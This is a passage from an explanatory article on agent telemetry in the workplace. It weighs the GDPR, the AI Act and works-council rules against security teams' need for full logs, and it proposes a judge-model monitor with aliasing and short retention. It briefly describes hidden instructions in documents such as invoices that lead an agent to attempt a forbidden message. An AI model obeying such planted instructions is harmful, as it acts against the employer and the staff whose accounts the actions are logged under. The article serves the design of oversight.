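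The company must carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data-protection authorities gave a company's systematic monitoring of its employees' activities as an example of processing that needs one. A log of every request an accountant makes comes close to that description, even if the company built it to watch the agent. For high-risk AI systems, Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's instructions and technical information in this assessment.

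Employment rules also vary by country. Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules on employees' data, including rules on workplace monitoring. The amended AI Act also allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In Germany, a works council has a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An operator there may need the council's agreement before turning on agent telemetry, so it makes sense to involve the council while the logged fields can still be changed.

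### How much content a security team needs

Security teams have a good argument for logging full content, because metadata often can't show why an agent did something. Snowflake's reviewers, for example, needed the original requests to tell authorised work from attacks. D'Souza of Asymptote Labs told Help Net Security that security teams need to see agent activity to protect the company from "catastrophic loss". A team also can't know in advance which text it will need, because the hidden instruction that misleads an agent next month might be in an invoice that looks ordinary today.

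The argument for collecting less is that a company that stores everything mostly keeps data from runs in which nothing went wrong. If one run in 1,000 is bad, it keeps the content of 999 good runs for each bad one, including data about everyone in them. Much of this content may not help with oversight. The Australian agency and its partners note that the contextual data in agent logs is often repetitive or "superfluous to effective oversight".

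The company may also blame the wrong person. If a hidden instruction makes the agent try to send a forbidden message, the refused call appears in the log under the accountant's code, although she did nothing wrong. Snowflake tells its reviewers to treat a finding as a reason to investigate, not as a conclusion about a person's intent or conduct. An employer should apply the same rule before using agent logs in a disciplinary case.

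D'Souza accepts that developers must be able to trust how companies use this visibility. He plans to add policy controls for sensitive fields and limits on which groups of users can see the data. Such limits help keep out curious colleagues, but the employer still decides how the data is used, which may be what worries developers most.

The company could better reconcile the two sides by storing less than the monitor reads. A judge model could read the full content of each run, with names replaced by aliases, and return a verdict within minutes. The company would keep the content of flagged runs and delete the rest after a few days, except for the short argument values that the baseline needs. It could also replace the accountant's code with an alias everywhere except in an open case, which would make it harder to study her working hours.

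This design still has drawbacks. The company couldn't test an improved monitor on last year's ordinary runs, because their content would be gone. If the judge missed a bad run, an analyst might have nothing to examine when somebody noticed it later. Reviewers also read a random sample of unflagged runs to estimate recall, and most of that data is about people who did nothing unusual. The company can keep the sample small, give reviewers the aliased version first, and delete the sample after the test.
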